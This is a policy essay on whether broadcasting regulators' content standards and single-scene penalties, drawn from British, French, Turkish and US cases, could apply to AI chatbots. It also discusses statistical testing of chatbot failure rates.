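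Responsibility for online safety looks like the best predictor of which regulator will take on AI content. A regulator that supervises social media already has codes, investigators and contacts at the companies, so widening its remit is quicker than creating a new body. The British plan to bring standalone chatbots under the Online Safety Act follows this pattern. Australia gave online safety to a commissioner separate from its broadcasting regulator, and AI companions went to that commissioner too. In Türkiye, the telecoms regulator BTK dealt with Grok because it enforced the internet law, even though the broadcasting regulator RTÜK had far more experience of judging content.

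The effect of a separate AI authority is harder to judge. South Korea's law suggests that such an authority will take charge of at least the labelling rules. France and Italy appear to support this, but are weak examples because EU law gives the AI Office authority over the largest chatbots regardless of how a country organises its own regulators. China shows that, even without a specialist AI body, authority can go to a powerful internet regulator instead of the media regulator.

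Scandals explain when governments act better than they explain which authority acts. After the Grok images, privacy regulators, a ministry, a telecoms and broadcasting regulator, the European Commission and American prosecutors each acted under laws they already had. Italy's first action against ChatGPT followed a data leak, which was a natural case for its privacy authority, the Garante. Scandals about children are probably somewhat more likely to go to media regulators, because protecting children from unsuitable material has long been part of their work, but the Garante also handled the case over Replika's lack of age checks.

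The evidence for any of this is thin. Only two cases are clearly positive, and both had all three features, so the features' effects cannot be separated. Ofcom and MCMC also both regulate telecoms, which may matter as much as the features listed here, because it makes them larger and more technical than a regulator that deals only with programmes. Several of the cases are responses to the same scandal, so they are not independent. The list also includes only authorities that acted, which leaves out countries where a media regulator had the mandate and did nothing about chatbots.

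Malaysia may soon provide a better test, because its government is drafting a bill on the use of AI. If the bill creates an AI authority but leaves harmful chatbot content to MCMC, that would be good evidence that the online safety mandate matters more than the lack of a specialist body.

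## Whether the reasons for broadcasting rules apply to chatbots

British television channels, unlike newspapers, can't tell their audience which party to vote for. Courts and legislators have given four main reasons for regulating broadcast speech more strictly than print: frequencies are scarce, programmes enter homes where children can hear them, television has unusual power over opinion, and a licence is a privilege that carries duties. A media regulator that wants to extend its content rules to chatbots needs at least one of these reasons to apply to chatbots, or a new reason.

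### Scarce frequencies

The best-known version of the scarcity argument comes from *Red Lion* (1969), in which the US Supreme Court upheld the "fairness doctrine" of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the broadcasting regulator. The doctrine required stations to cover public issues and air opposing views. One station had aired an attack on the writer Fred Cook, and the FCC ruled that it had to offer him time to reply.

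The court started from the fact that radio signals on the same frequency drown each other out. If 100 people want licences and there are only ten frequencies, the government has to turn 90 of them away. The other ten can broadcast only because the state keeps everyone else off their frequencies. The court concluded that the state may require them to share the airtime and to act as a "proxy or fiduciary" for the community. It put the public's right to hear a range of views above the station's right to choose what to air.

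The first premise is false for chatbots. They don't interfere with one another, and a start-up can rent a model and open a service without forcing another to close. The best reply is that money now limits entry as frequencies once did, because few companies can afford to train a leading model. In a footnote, the court left open whether economic scarcity could justify the same rules for radio. Five years later it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers, although the law's defenders had pointed to the shrinking number of competing papers.

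There is good reason to treat scarce frequencies and scarce computing power differently. A government that allocates frequencies bars the unsuccessful applicants from broadcasting, so it owes them something. It does nothing comparable to a company that can't afford enough computing power. High costs are a reason for competition policy, or perhaps for publicly funded models, but not for rules about what a chatbot's answers should contain.

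Scarcity is also a weaker argument for regulating broadcasting than it was in 1969. In *Case of NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova*, three dissenting European judges, Lemmens, Jelić and Pavli (2022), criticised their colleagues for not discussing whether digital transmission and online media had undermined the scarcity argument. They still thought television needed careful regulation, at least for now.

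### The home and the child listener

One afternoon in October 1973, a New York radio station played a monologue by the comedian George Carlin about words nobody could say on the air. A father who heard it while driving with his young son complained. The FCC found the broadcast indecent but imposed no formal penalty, and the US Supreme Court upheld its decision in *Pacifica* (1978).

The court gave two reasons for allowing the FCC to push offensive material towards hours when fewer children would hear it. Broadcasts reach people at home, where they cannot completely avoid such material, and children can understand a broadcast before they can read. A radio station can't tell who is listening, so it can't turn children away as a bookshop can.

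Intrusion is a poor description of most chatbot use. In a 1973 case on political advertising, the US Supreme Court accepted that viewers and listeners are a kind of "captive audience", but a chatbot user has opened the app and asked a question. Exceptions include a companion app that sends the first message and a chatbot that gives a sexual reply to an innocent request. The *Pacifica* judges said their decision did not cover a two-way radio conversation between a cab driver and a dispatcher, and they distinguished public broadcasts from letters in sealed envelopes. A chatbot conversation is closer to the cab radio conversation and the sealed letter than to the broadcast of Carlin's monologue.

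The premise about children is much stronger, since most British children now use AI chatbots. In one respect, the case for protecting them is better than it was for radio, because a parent is unlikely to overhear a typed conversation, whereas the father in *Pacifica* heard the monologue because he was in the car with his child. A chatbot can also respond to what a child confides.

However, a chatbot provider, unlike a radio station, can check a user's age and give children different answers. The argument therefore supports rules for children's accounts but not a permanent watershed for adults. If children can get round the age checks as easily as Replika's users could in Italy, though, a regulator could argue, as the FCC did, that the only reliable protection is to restrict the material for everyone.

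### Power over opinion

European judges have relied more on broadcasting's influence. In 2012 Moldova's broadcasting regulator revoked the licence of NIT, a channel whose news favoured the Communist opposition, after repeatedly penalising it for similar breaches. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the decision in 2022. It reasoned that audiovisual media have a "more immediate and powerful effect" than print, because images convey meanings that text can't and because people watch in the intimacy of their homes. If one economic or political group dominated such a medium, it could put pressure on broadcasters and narrow public debate. The court concluded that the state has a duty to guarantee pluralism, meaning that the public can find a real variety of political views.

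The court supported the premise about broadcasting's power with its own earlier judgments and cited no audience research. In an earlier European Court of Human Rights case about a ban limited to radio and television, a dissenting opinion argued that information from the internet and social networks was gradually coming to have as much impact as broadcasts, if not more.

A text chatbot has no pictures or presenter, but it can address an undecided voter's specific doubt. A few companies' chatbots answer a very large number of questions, so even a small slant could affect many votes. If ten million undecided voters consulted the same chatbot and it changed one vote in 200, the 50,000 changed votes could decide a close election. The slant would be harder to notice than a newspaper's, which readers can see on the front page, because it would be spread across private answers that nobody compares.

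The main objection is that influence alone doesn't justify such rules. Popular newspapers influence voters too, and democracies generally let them take sides. A chatbot may also change someone's mind by giving accurate information, which is hardly harmful. And if a few chatbots do have this much power over opinion, a regulator that could adjust their political answers would have even more, because its orders would apply to all of them.

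Someone can accept the influence argument without concluding that every chatbot must be balanced. In the NIT case, the European Court of Human Rights distinguished internal pluralism, which is balance within one broadcaster's programmes, from external pluralism, which is variety across broadcasters. It said that effective variety can make up for one channel's lack of balance. Nearly all of the 34 states it surveyed required political pluralism from public broadcasters, but only 20 of the states or local jurisdictions required it from private ones. A government could therefore try to make switching between chatbots easy and let each have its own slant. This would work badly if most people used whichever assistant came with their phone, and the court warned that having several channels is not enough by itself.

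### A licence with duties

Under the American law described in *Red Lion*, a licence let a station use its frequency for up to three years, unless the FCC renewed it, but did not give the station ownership. The argument is that because the state grants something valuable and the company chooses to accept it, the state may attach conditions that it could not impose on a newspaper. The European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows states to license broadcasting, television and cinema companies, and the European Court of Human Rights has accepted conditions on a station's nature and objectives as well as technical ones.

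In *Pacifica*, the US Supreme Court recounted an early case involving something quite like a chatbot. A doctor who controlled a radio station used it to answer listeners' medical questions, often prescribing mixtures made by his own pharmaceutical association. The regulator refused to renew the station's licence, and in 1931 an appeal court rejected the claim that this was censorship. A chatbot that steered patients towards its owner's pills would be just as worrying. But the regulator could act against the doctor because he needed a licence to broadcast, and an AI provider usually needs no such licence.

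Parliament could create a chatbot licence, but the licence couldn't justify the duties attached to it, because with no frequencies to allocate, it would exist mainly to impose those duties.

Broadcasting licences have started to apply where the spectrum scarcity that led to them is absent. *Statement of Facts and Grounds* (2026), filed by Good Law Project, a campaigning non-profit that is suing Ofcom, states that the channel Talk has apparently left conventional television and now broadcasts only online. Ofcom says its Broadcasting Code still applies to the channel. This shows that a licence can impose content duties online, but Talk, unlike a chatbot, still makes programmes for a general audience.

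A chatbot licence would face a further legal problem in Europe because the Convention's licensing clause doesn't mention AI services. A government would therefore probably have to defend political content rules under the ordinary test for restricting speech, which requires them to be clear in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society. It might succeed, because the European court has accepted impartial broadcasting as a way of protecting the rights of others.

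### A letter or a product

Many people would say that a chatbot's answer is much more like private correspondence than a broadcast. One person asks for it and reads it, and no democracy would let a regulator check letters for political balance. The best reply is that a person writes a letter to somebody in particular, whereas a provider can change its chatbot's answers to millions of people with a single new instruction.

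That reply weakens the company's claim to be left alone, but not the user's claim to privacy. A regulator can respect users' privacy by testing the service with its own questions instead of reading their conversations.

The other common comparison is with a product. If a chatbot tells someone to clean a bathroom with bleach mixed with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas, it seems natural to call the answer defective, like a kettle that gives electric shocks. The test in product safety is whether the company could have foreseen the harm and taken reasonable precautions. That test doesn't depend on a theory about public debate or on how many people saw the answer.

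The product comparison works well for dangerous instructions but badly for opinions. Engineers can agree on what makes a kettle safe, but there is no agreed standard for calling a left-wing or right-wing answer on taxation "defective."

### Illegality, impartiality and values

The British government's plan for chatbots uses illegality as its standard, which leaves lawful political opinions alone, however one-sided they are.

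Impartiality rules cover much more lawful speech. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code requires "due" impartiality, meaning impartiality appropriate to the subject and the type of programme. On major political controversies and major matters of current policy, broadcasters must include an appropriately wide range of significant views and give them due weight. They can do this in one programme or across several linked ones.

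Even the more mechanical parts of the Code can be hard to apply. The Code bars politicians from acting as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in "news programmes", with rare exceptions. Ofcom found that GB News had broken this rule in two 2023 programmes in which Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, read out a court verdict against Donald Trump and interviewed a reporter at the scene of a crime. A High Court judge quashed both decisions because these were current affairs programmes (Tobitt (2025), *GB News wins Ofcom judicial review*). Ofcom could still apply its general impartiality rule, which the judge said required a "fully contextual assessment", but both sides agreed that the content had not been partial. Ofcom did not reinvestigate, and it withdrew three similar findings against the channel two weeks later (Ofcom (2025)).

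France judges a channel's output as a whole. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, had complained that the news channel CNews lacked a diversity of views, and the regulator, Arcom, replied that it only had to count politicians' airtime. In February 2024 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, disagreed. Its *Pluralism and independence* (2024) explains that Arcom must consider everyone who speaks on a channel, including presenters, commentators and guests. The court left Arcom to work out how, and did not decide whether CNews had broken the law.

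Four organisations then asked Arcom to make nine television channels and five radio stations allocate speaking time according to the weight of each current of opinion in French society. Arcom refused, and the court upheld its decision in July 2025. According to the Conseil d'État's *Pluralism in television and radio*, Arcom must look for a "clear and lasting imbalance" over a sufficiently long period, without classifying individual speakers by their opinions. The ban on classifying speakers stops officials from keeping a register of left-wing and right-wing guests, but it also makes it hard to explain how they would recognise an imbalance.

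Turkish law adds a standard based on values. The 2011 English text of Law No. 6112 on WIPO's website protects national and moral values, general morality and "the principle of family protection". RTÜK applied these rules to a November 2025 episode of a Kanal D drama, which it said normalised "distorted relationships", according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group founded by exiled Turkish journalists. In March 2025 RTÜK also signed a protocol with the Istanbul Family Foundation to align digital media and television content with family values, according to CEETV's *Turkish regulator set to align media with 'pro-family protocol'* (2025). A writer cannot determine from any of this which relationships count as distorted.

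### Which party has the better economic policy?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which party has the better economic policy. The chatbot could choose a party and give reasons, compare the parties and leave the choice to the user, or decline to answer. The table shows how the three standards would apply if they covered chatbots.

| Answer | Illegality | Impartiality | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a party | Allowed | Probably a breach under the British rules; under the French test, depends on the pattern across many answers | Depends on the policies it praises |
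| Compares the parties | Allowed | Probably allowed if the choice of parties and the weight given to each are acceptable | Depends on how it describes the policies |
| Declines to answer | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

The illegality standard gives a clear result because it requires only that an answer be legal. An answer that backed one party and invented a growth figure would be bad, but it would not normally be a crime.

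The impartiality standard rules out an open endorsement but gives much less guidance on how to compare parties. Suppose one of four parties won 15% of the votes but only 1% of the seats. In a 400-word answer, that party would get 60 words if space were divided by votes, four if by seats, and 100 if equally. "Due weight" doesn't specify which division is right. It also doesn't settle what the chatbot should do if most economists think one party's figures don't add up, since leaving this out would mislead the user and including it would favour the other parties.

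The Code forbids broadcasters to misrepresent views and facts, but its treatment of errors is also in dispute. According to Good Law Project, Ofcom holds that an inaccuracy does not break this rule as long as due impartiality is preserved. The group argues that misrepresentation is a breach in itself. If a chatbot gave a well-balanced comparison but got one party's income tax rate wrong, it would break the rule on the group's reading but not on Ofcom's. The same lawsuit also concerns when a subject is "major" enough to require a wide range of views. Ofcom had decided that the trans issues discussed in nine Talk programmes were not major, and the group accuses it of splitting one large controversy into small topics. General economic policy would surely count as major, but a question about a single party's plan for freeports might not.

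Chatbot users can also choose the angle of an answer, which broadcast audiences can't. Impartiality rules protect people who did not choose the angle, so they offer little help when the user did. For example, a user comparing parties might say, "I mostly care about reducing the national debt." If one party plans to borrow far less than the others, it would be odd for the chatbot not to say so. Someone preparing for a debate might ask only for the best case for one side.

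Under the French test, a single answer would matter very little. Arcom could ask the question 1,000 times in different words and count which party came out ahead. If the same party won 900 times, the imbalance would be clear, and asking again a few months later would show whether it lasted. But the court's test doesn't define the right result, which could be an even split, a split that follows public support, or whatever the economic evidence supports.

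The values standard is the least predictable. Suppose one Turkish party wants to fund nurseries so that more mothers can work, while another wants to pay parents who stay at home. A chatbot says the nursery plan would probably increase national income more. RTÜK could treat this as an ordinary economic forecast or as an attack on the family, and the wording of the law supports either view. In the 2011 text, another clause of the same article prohibits programmes contrary to gender equality, which could count in the answer's favour. Article 8 also bars media services from favouring political parties, so a chatbot that endorsed one would conflict with that rule too.

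### How precise the standards could be

A regulator could apply illegality to a model more precisely than the other two standards, especially where the law defines the forbidden material itself, as it does for child abuse images. Illegality is less precise for offences that depend on a person's intent. Its scope also depends on a country's criminal law, so in Türkiye, where insulting the president is a crime, a rule against illegal output would restrict political criticism too. The regulator would have discretion mostly in judging a provider's precautions.

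Consistency, one part of impartiality, could be almost as precise. A regulator could ask a chatbot to write a critical speech about each party leader, changing only the name, and see whether it refused for only some of them. It could do the same with requests for jokes, slogans or manifesto summaries. A rule against unexplained differences would give developers something to test before release. It wouldn't guarantee fair answers, since a chatbot could be equally unhelpful about everyone.

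Full due impartiality would give the regulator wide discretion, but that doesn't automatically make it unlawful. When broadcasters complained in *Red Lion* that their duties were too vague, the US Supreme Court replied that past decisions had made the rules more precise and that the FCC would not punish stations in new situations without warning. The European Court of Human Rights also accepts some vagueness if people can reasonably foresee the consequences of their actions, with legal advice if necessary. Ofcom could build up a similar body of decisions for chatbots. But the GB News case, which depended on what counts as a news programme, arose nearly two decades after the Code took effect.

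Better measurement would reduce this discretion only a little. In the NIT case, Lemmens and colleagues objected that the Moldovan regulator had monitored only five days of news, and they thought judging balance would always be partly subjective. A regulator can sample a chatbot far more thoroughly, but it would still have to choose the questions, decide which parties to include and define a fair distribution of answers.

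A values standard would give the regulator the most discretion and make past decisions less useful to developers. A ruling against one television drama offers very little guidance on how a model should discuss divorce, childcare or a woman's decision to move abroad for work. Developers would have to guess what officials would object to, and according to *30 Years of Censorship*, by the free-speech group MLSA, RTÜK has interpreted even "neutrality" as support for the government.

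## Penalties for single scenes and whether they fit AI outputs

When RTÜK penalises a company over a drama, it is usually because of one scene or episode, however much unobjectionable material surrounds it. RTÜK has long used such sanctions against television channels and now uses them against streaming services too. A chatbot would be harder to penalise this way, because it has no episodes and might produce a bad answer only once in 100,000 requests.

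### How a scene becomes a fine

When RTÜK objects to a passage, it must match the passage to a clause of Article 8. At least five of the nine council members must vote the same way, and none may abstain. The clause determines the range of the penalty. In the text of Law No. 6112 on Alomaliye, breaches of 12 clauses and a few specific bans, such as the one on dating shows, are punishable by fines of 2% to 5%, suspensions and catalogue removals. A breach of any other clause carries a fine of 1% to 3%.

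The fine is based on the channel's gross income from advertising, sponsorship, teleshopping and product placement in the month before RTÜK detected the breach. If a channel earned 200 million lira from these sources in March, and RTÜK decides that a scene it detected in April offends against national and moral values, the fine would be between 4 million and 10 million lira, or about $210,000 at most. For an inaccurate news report, the range would be 2 million to 6 million lira.

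Suspension can cost much more than the fine, because the replacement programmes carry no advertising. If each weekly episode of a series brings in 15 million lira, losing five costs the channel 75 million.

The more serious category has grown. It had seven clauses when the Constitutional Court of Turkey summarised the penalty article in 2014, and the clause on national and moral values was not among them. Breaching that clause can now lead to suspension and removal. RTÜK found it breached more often than any other clause in 2025, according to *RTÜK'ün 2025 Raporu* (2026), a news summary of the council's annual report.

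Frequent breaches can take a whole channel off the air, even if none of them involves terrorism, hatred or the integrity of the state. A channel that commits more than 20 lesser breaches within a year of receiving a penalty is suspended for up to five days. If it repeats them again, it is suspended for longer and then loses its licence.

Broadcasters have 15 days to challenge a penalty. In 2025, RTÜK issued 129 sanctions and broadcasters filed 127 lawsuits, so they seem to contest most sanctions. RTÜK won 41 of the cases, but others may still be pending, so this is weak evidence of how often it loses.

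### A wedding drama and a religious order

*Kızılcık Şerbeti* (Cranberry Sherbet) is a popular Show TV series about a secular family and a conservative one whose children marry. On 7 April 2023 RTÜK banned it for five weeks over a scene of violence against a woman, according to Duvar English's *RTÜK blocks broadcast of famous Turkish series*. The notice arrived by email on a Friday evening and interrupted an episode already on air, Medya News reported. No Turkish series had been suspended for so long before.

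A court quickly stayed the ban, but on 14 April the channel still had to fill the slot with a documentary about Islamophobia. An appeal court then lifted the ban, and Duvar English's *Famous Turkish series will start airing this week after court’s decision* reported that the series would return on 28 April. The appeal court's decision cut two weeks from the five-week ban, but viewers and advertisers had already missed episodes.

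The case also shows how a regulator that judges a passage by itself could easily mistake criticism for approval. Medya News describes the series as a feminist critique of gender roles, and a drama can hardly criticise violence against women without showing or mentioning it.

In December 2023 RTÜK fined the channel Fox 3% and suspended two episodes of *Kızıl Goncalar*, a drama about a religious order, again citing national and moral values. The series returned and went on to a second season. RTÜK has also penalized scenes of violence. It fined Show TV 2% over scenes in *Veliaht* that it said "normalized violence", according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s broadcast regulator fines 2 TV stations*. *RTÜK'ten gündüz kuşağı programlarına ve iki diziye ceza* (Can, 2026) reports fines in June 2026 on two more series and three daytime programmes for encouraging violence and harming children's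 development.

These decisions can come quickly. RTÜK announced a fine and a suspension eight days after the channel TLC showed the violent film *Kill!* on 13 April 2026, according to Turkish Minute's *Turkey’s media regulator fines 3 TV stations, suspends programs over content rulings* (2026).

### Removing titles from streaming catalogues

In September 2020 RTÜK ordered Netflix to block *Cuties*, a French film about an 11-year-old girl who joins a dance group, on the grounds that it exploited children. The order came six days before the film was due to be released, which is hard to reconcile with the law's ban on vetting content in advance. In July 2024 RTÜK's then president, Ebubekir Şahin, called the animated series *Sausage Party: Foodtopia* "depravity" on social media. A week later RTÜK ordered Netflix to remove it, according to Duvar English's *Turkish media watchdog RTÜK removes ‘obscene’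 content from Netflix, MUBI*.

On 18 September 2025, RTÜK fined five streaming services, and the films it objected to became unavailable in Türkiye. These included *Benedetta* on MUBI and *All of Us Strangers* on Disney+, according to Global Voices' *Watch out! Authorities in Turkey are on the lookout for obscenity* (2025). Bianet's *RTÜK fines streaming platforms, orders removal of films over anti-family content* puts the fines at 3% of annual revenue in Türkiye. That would be a large sum, but the law bases fines on a single month's revenue, and Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s media watchdog fines streaming platforms over ‘immorality’ and ‘obscenity’* refers only to advertising revenue.

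The four-platform action of August 2026 was similar. *RTÜK'ten 4 dijital platforma üst sınırdan ceza* (Candan, 2026) reports that RTÜK said an HBO Max documentary about Robin Byrd displayed pornography and legitimised same-sex relations. The council also objected to slow-motion blood, severed limbs and constant nudity in *Spartacus: House of Ashur* on Prime Video. It penalised Netflix over the *Heartstopper* film even though the film carried an 18+ rating and a notice referring to a government board's decision that the book was unsuitable for minors. A warning label therefore does not protect a platform when the objection is to the content itself. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Turkey fines Netflix, HBO and Disney+ for promoting homosexuality* reports that RTÜK also wanted *A Teacher* removed.

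The fines on platforms are small. Haber's *RTÜK 4 dijital platforma ceza verdi* (2026) put the August penalties at 250,000 lira, about $5,200, and objected that domestic channels pay millions. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s media regulator imposes $2.3 mln in fines* reported seven fines on platforms in the first half of 2026, totalling 2.8 million lira. These averaged 400,000 lira, compared with 2.9 million for all 39 of RTÜK's fines in the period. Because the fines don't take subscription income into account, removal from the catalogue matters more than the fine.

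HBO Max's drama *Jasmine* shows how a platform may respond. The series, about an escort who needs a heart transplant, began on 12 December 2025, and RTÜK opened an inquiry within days. It told HBO Max to take the series down in the meantime, but HBO Max refused. RTÜK then imposed a 5% fine and ordered the removal of four episodes. In February 2026, HBO Max withdrew the whole series from Türkiye rather than offer an incomplete one, but kept it available in other countries, according to Turkish Minute's *HBO Max pulls Jasmine from Turkey after broadcasting regulator fines platform* (2026). Turkish viewers therefore lost access to every episode, although the order covered only four, and the series itself did not change.

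### Do producers change their scripts?

It is difficult to show that penalties make writers more cautious, because a scene that nobody filmed leaves no record. In one of the clearest Turkish examples, which did not involve RTÜK, Netflix cancelled the series *If Only* in July 2020, shortly before filming. Its writer, Ece Yörenç, said the authorities had refused a permit because of a gay character. This is good evidence that an official objection can stop a project, but it doesn't show that fear of a later fine would have changed the script.

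RTÜK's record with streaming services suggests that they comply after it acts more than they censor themselves beforehand. Ten titles left Turkish catalogues in 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Data*. Yet in August 2026 RTÜK again found content to punish on Netflix, Prime Video, HBO Max and Disney+, over much the same subjects. It would have found less if the services had been screening their catalogues thoroughly for Türkiye.

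International films probably earn too little in Türkiye for RTÜK to influence their scripts, and distributors can withdraw them there. A five-week suspension would do much more harm to a Turkish series made for one channel, so self-censorship is more likely, although the evidence for this is indirect.

### When single items add up

The French channel C8 is the best-known example of a regulator moving from penalising single items to judging the whole broadcaster. In 2017 Arcom's predecessor, the CSA, fined C8 €3 million after its star presenter, Cyril Hanouna, tricked gay men into talking about sex on live television. In February 2023 Arcom fined the channel €3.5 million because Hanouna insulted Louis Boyard, a member of parliament, on air. C8's fines eventually totalled about €7.6 million, and Hanouna kept his programme throughout.

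When C8's frequency came up for renewal, Arcom had 24 candidates for 15 frequencies, and in July 2024 it left C8 out. The Conseil d'État upheld the decision in February 2025, accepting that Arcom could take the channel's repeated breaches into account, and C8 went off the air at the end of that month. The individual fines had achieved little, but the record they created helped other applicants win the frequency. A chatbot provider never faces this kind of contest because it needs no frequency.

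Ofcom also considers whether breaches form a pattern. In 2019 it fined the Russian state channel RT £200,000 over seven programmes broadcast within six weeks. One slanted programme might be an editor's mistake, but seven in so short a time are evidence of how the channel is run. Ofcom also cited repetition when it fined GB News £100,000. But a pattern is reliable evidence only if the individual findings are sound, and GB News later had two findings quashed in court and three more withdrawn.

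Counting breaches works reasonably well for television because every channel has the same 24 hours a day to fill. If one channel commits 20 breaches in a year and another commits two, the first is very probably worse run. AI services don't share a fixed volume of output, since one may answer a thousand times as many requests as another.

### How an output differs from a scene

A broadcast scene is fixed, public and the same for everyone, so a judge can check whether RTÜK described it fairly. A chatbot's answer is usually private and may be different for the next user, and the user who complains may have edited the screenshot. The regulator could check the screenshot against the provider's logs, but it would then be reading a private conversation and should preferably have the user's consent.

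The user also helps cause the output. A sexual reply to an innocent question and bomb instructions obtained by disguising the request for three hours both reveal faults, but of different kinds, and most people would blame the provider less for the second. A live phone-in is partly comparable, and Turkish law holds the channel responsible for what a caller says. That seems fair because the caller is addressing the public through the channel, which can use a short delay to cut them off. A private reply that a chatbot user provokes affects only that user, unless it helps them hurt someone else.

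RTÜK's remedies would also fit AI outputs poorly. The nearest equivalent to suspending a programme would be switching off a feature, such as editing photographs of real people. This could be sensible if the feature kept failing, but excessive if one user had forced a single bad result out of it.

Penalties for single scenes work as usual on AI-made films and series that appear on television or in a streaming catalogue, because these are as fixed and public as any others.

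### Fifty failures a day

Suppose a chatbot receives 5 million requests a day on subjects where a wrong answer could break the rules, and it fails once in every 100,000. It produces 50 bad answers a day, or 18,250 a year. If RTÜK's limit of 20 lesser breaches applied and RTÜK somehow detected every failure, the service would exceed the limit in about ten hours.

A fixed fine for each bad answer would also treat very different services alike. The table assumes a fine of £1,000 per failure.

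| Service | Requests a day | Failure rate | Failures a year | Total fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and careful | 5 million | 1 in 100,000 | 18,250 | £18.25 million |
| Small and careless | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 18,250 | £18.25 million |
| Tiny and careless | 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,825 | £1.825 million |

A user of either careless service, the small one or the tiny one, is 100 times as likely to get a bad answer as a user of the large one. But the small service pays the same fine as the large one, and the tiny service pays a tenth as much. Basing the fine on the provider's revenue, as Türkiye does, would change the amounts, but they would still depend on how many failures the regulator counted.

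This result is defensible, because the large service does cause 18,250 bad answers, and a factory that emits more smoke pays more pollution tax even if its filters are excellent. A charge per failure would be quite a good incentive if each failure did a known amount of harm and the regulator detected them all, but neither condition holds for chatbots. A wrong voting date may stop someone from voting or have no effect, and the regulator would hear about only the small fraction of failures that users noticed and reported. The provider's bill would then depend heavily on whether it had become a popular target for complaints. A fine is also meant to express blame, but a failure rate of one in 100,000 may be the best that anyone can currently achieve.

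A single screenshot is very weak evidence of how often a chatbot fails. At 5 million requests a day, a chatbot that failed once in 1,000 requests would produce 5,000 bad answers a day, and one that failed once in 100,000 would produce 50. Either could produce enough bad answers for a newspaper to publish a shocking example every day.

The screenshot is much more informative if the regulator knows how many attempts it took. If the chatbot failed on one in 100,000 questions, a journalist who tried ten typical questions would have about a one in 10,000 chance of seeing a failure. A failure within ten tries would be strong evidence that the chatbot handles that type of question badly. A regulator testing for failures as rare as one in 100,000 would need about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of catching even one. Automated testing makes this feasible, but a person or program still has to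 judge the answers.

A regulator enforcing a system-level duty would instead look at whether the provider tested for this failure before launch, whether it measures how often the failure happens, and what it did when it found out. If the provider improves its filters and the rate falls to one in 500,000, it will still give 3,650 bad answers a year, each of which could attract a penalty under an item-level rule. Under a system-level duty, the improvement would be evidence in the provider's favour.

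### The case for penalising one output

The case for item-level penalties is stronger than it looks from these numbers. They are easy to understand, because RTÜK can name a scene and a clause, and even people who disagree with the decision know what they are arguing about. A finding that a provider's risk assessment was not "suitable and sufficient", the British term, is much harder for the public to judge. A thorough assessment may also leave the chatbot no safer, whereas a bad output is direct evidence of how the product behaves.

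Penalties for single scenes can also be decided faster. RTÜK took eight days to decide on the film shown on TLC, while Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision on X nine months after opening its Grok investigation. The comparison is a little unfair, because examining a company's safeguards takes much longer than watching a two-hour film. Fast decisions can also be wrong, as the court that lifted the *Kızılcık Şerbeti* ban found. Still, a careful decision next year does not help a teenager who is using a dangerous companion app this month.

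The best argument for acting on single outputs is that some people can show that a particular output harmed them. Suppose an image tool turns a teacher's staff photograph into a nude picture. Even if the tool refuses 99,999 similar requests, she still wants the provider to delete its copy, stop the tool from producing more images of her and, if the law allows it, tell her who made the picture. A system-level duty gives her none of this directly, because the regulator assesses risks to users in general.

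But a fine gives her none of it either, because the money goes to the state. She needs a quick individual remedy from a court, a data protection authority or the provider's own complaints system, with a penalty if the provider ignores it. The remedy does not have to depend on blame. A provider with excellent safeguards should still have to delete the picture, just as a careful newspaper still has to correct an error.

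Only some outputs are clear breaches on their own. An AI-made image of child abuse is unlawful in itself, so a regulator can call it a breach without knowing how often the system fails. It is much less clear that a chatbot's blunt description of a politician breaches any rule, and deciding such cases one by one would give regulators as much discretion as RTÜK's values standard does. Item-level penalties are therefore most defensible for material that is illegal in any context, especially where the provider had already received a warning about the same fault.

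### Using one output to test the system

A regulator could combine the two approaches by treating a bad output as a reason to investigate and reserving fines for what the investigation finds. The process might start when a user sends in an answer with the full conversation that led to it. The provider would confirm from its logs that the answer was genuine. It would deal with any identified victim's problem without waiting for the rest of the case.

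The regulator would then repeat the request in the same words. If 30 of 1,000 answers were bad, the failure rate for that request would be 3%, which the provider could not dismiss as a freak result. Trying different wordings would show whether the fault is confined to one phrase. Requests an ordinary user might make should count for more than elaborate attempts to defeat the safeguards.

Next, the regulator would ask what the provider knew and order it to fix the fault by a deadline. Repeating the test would then check whether the fix had worked. If 1,000 new attempts produced no bad answers, the regulator could be about 95% confident that the failure rate for those requests was now below 0.3%. It would fine the provider if the original safeguards had been plainly inadequate or if the fault remained after the deadline. Unlike most of RTÜK's penalties, this process would end with a measured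 change in what the system produces, as the fourth test requires.

Ofcom's Grok investigation already has some of this structure, because it began with reports of particular images and moved on to X's risk assessment and precautions. The process would still need a faster timetable and public results. The second test should also include wordings the provider has not seen, to guard against providers training a model to pass the regulator's exact questions.

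Even with better statistics, a regulator that wanted to investigate a particular company would always have an excuse, because any large chatbot will produce some bad answers every day. Television regulators have similar freedom, since hardly any channel would pass a review of every minute it broadcast, but with a chatbot officials can also generate the evidence themselves. A published threshold would help. It could, for example, require the regulator to show that the fault was serious, that it recurred in at least 1% of repeated tests, and that the regulator had put the same questions to rival services. The comparison with rivals would be especially useful because it would show whether the company was unusually bad or had been singled out because the regulator disliked it.

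## Political control of media regulators

A regulator that can choose its cases could target companies the government dislikes, and whether it would do so depends on how independent it is. There is a good deal of evidence on this from broadcasting, especially in Türkiye, where opposition members of the broadcasting regulator, RTÜK, publish their own counts of the channels it punishes.

### What counts as capture

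A regulator is politically captured when its decisions serve the government or party that controls its appointments, money or powers. Political influence alone does not amount to capture. For example, a regulator that enforces a parliament's ban on gambling adverts before 9pm against every channel is following a rule that elected politicians made openly and a later parliament can change. In industry capture, the regulator's decisions serve the companies it regulates, such as when officials go easy on firms they hope to work for.

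Regulators also make ordinary mistakes. Ofcom misread its own rule on politicians presenting news when it ruled against GB News over Jacob Rees-Mogg's programmes, but he belonged to the party then in government, so the mistake hardly served ministers. A useful check is to ask whether the regulator would also have punished a channel for making the same accusation against an opposition politician. If not, it is probably not just applying its rule.

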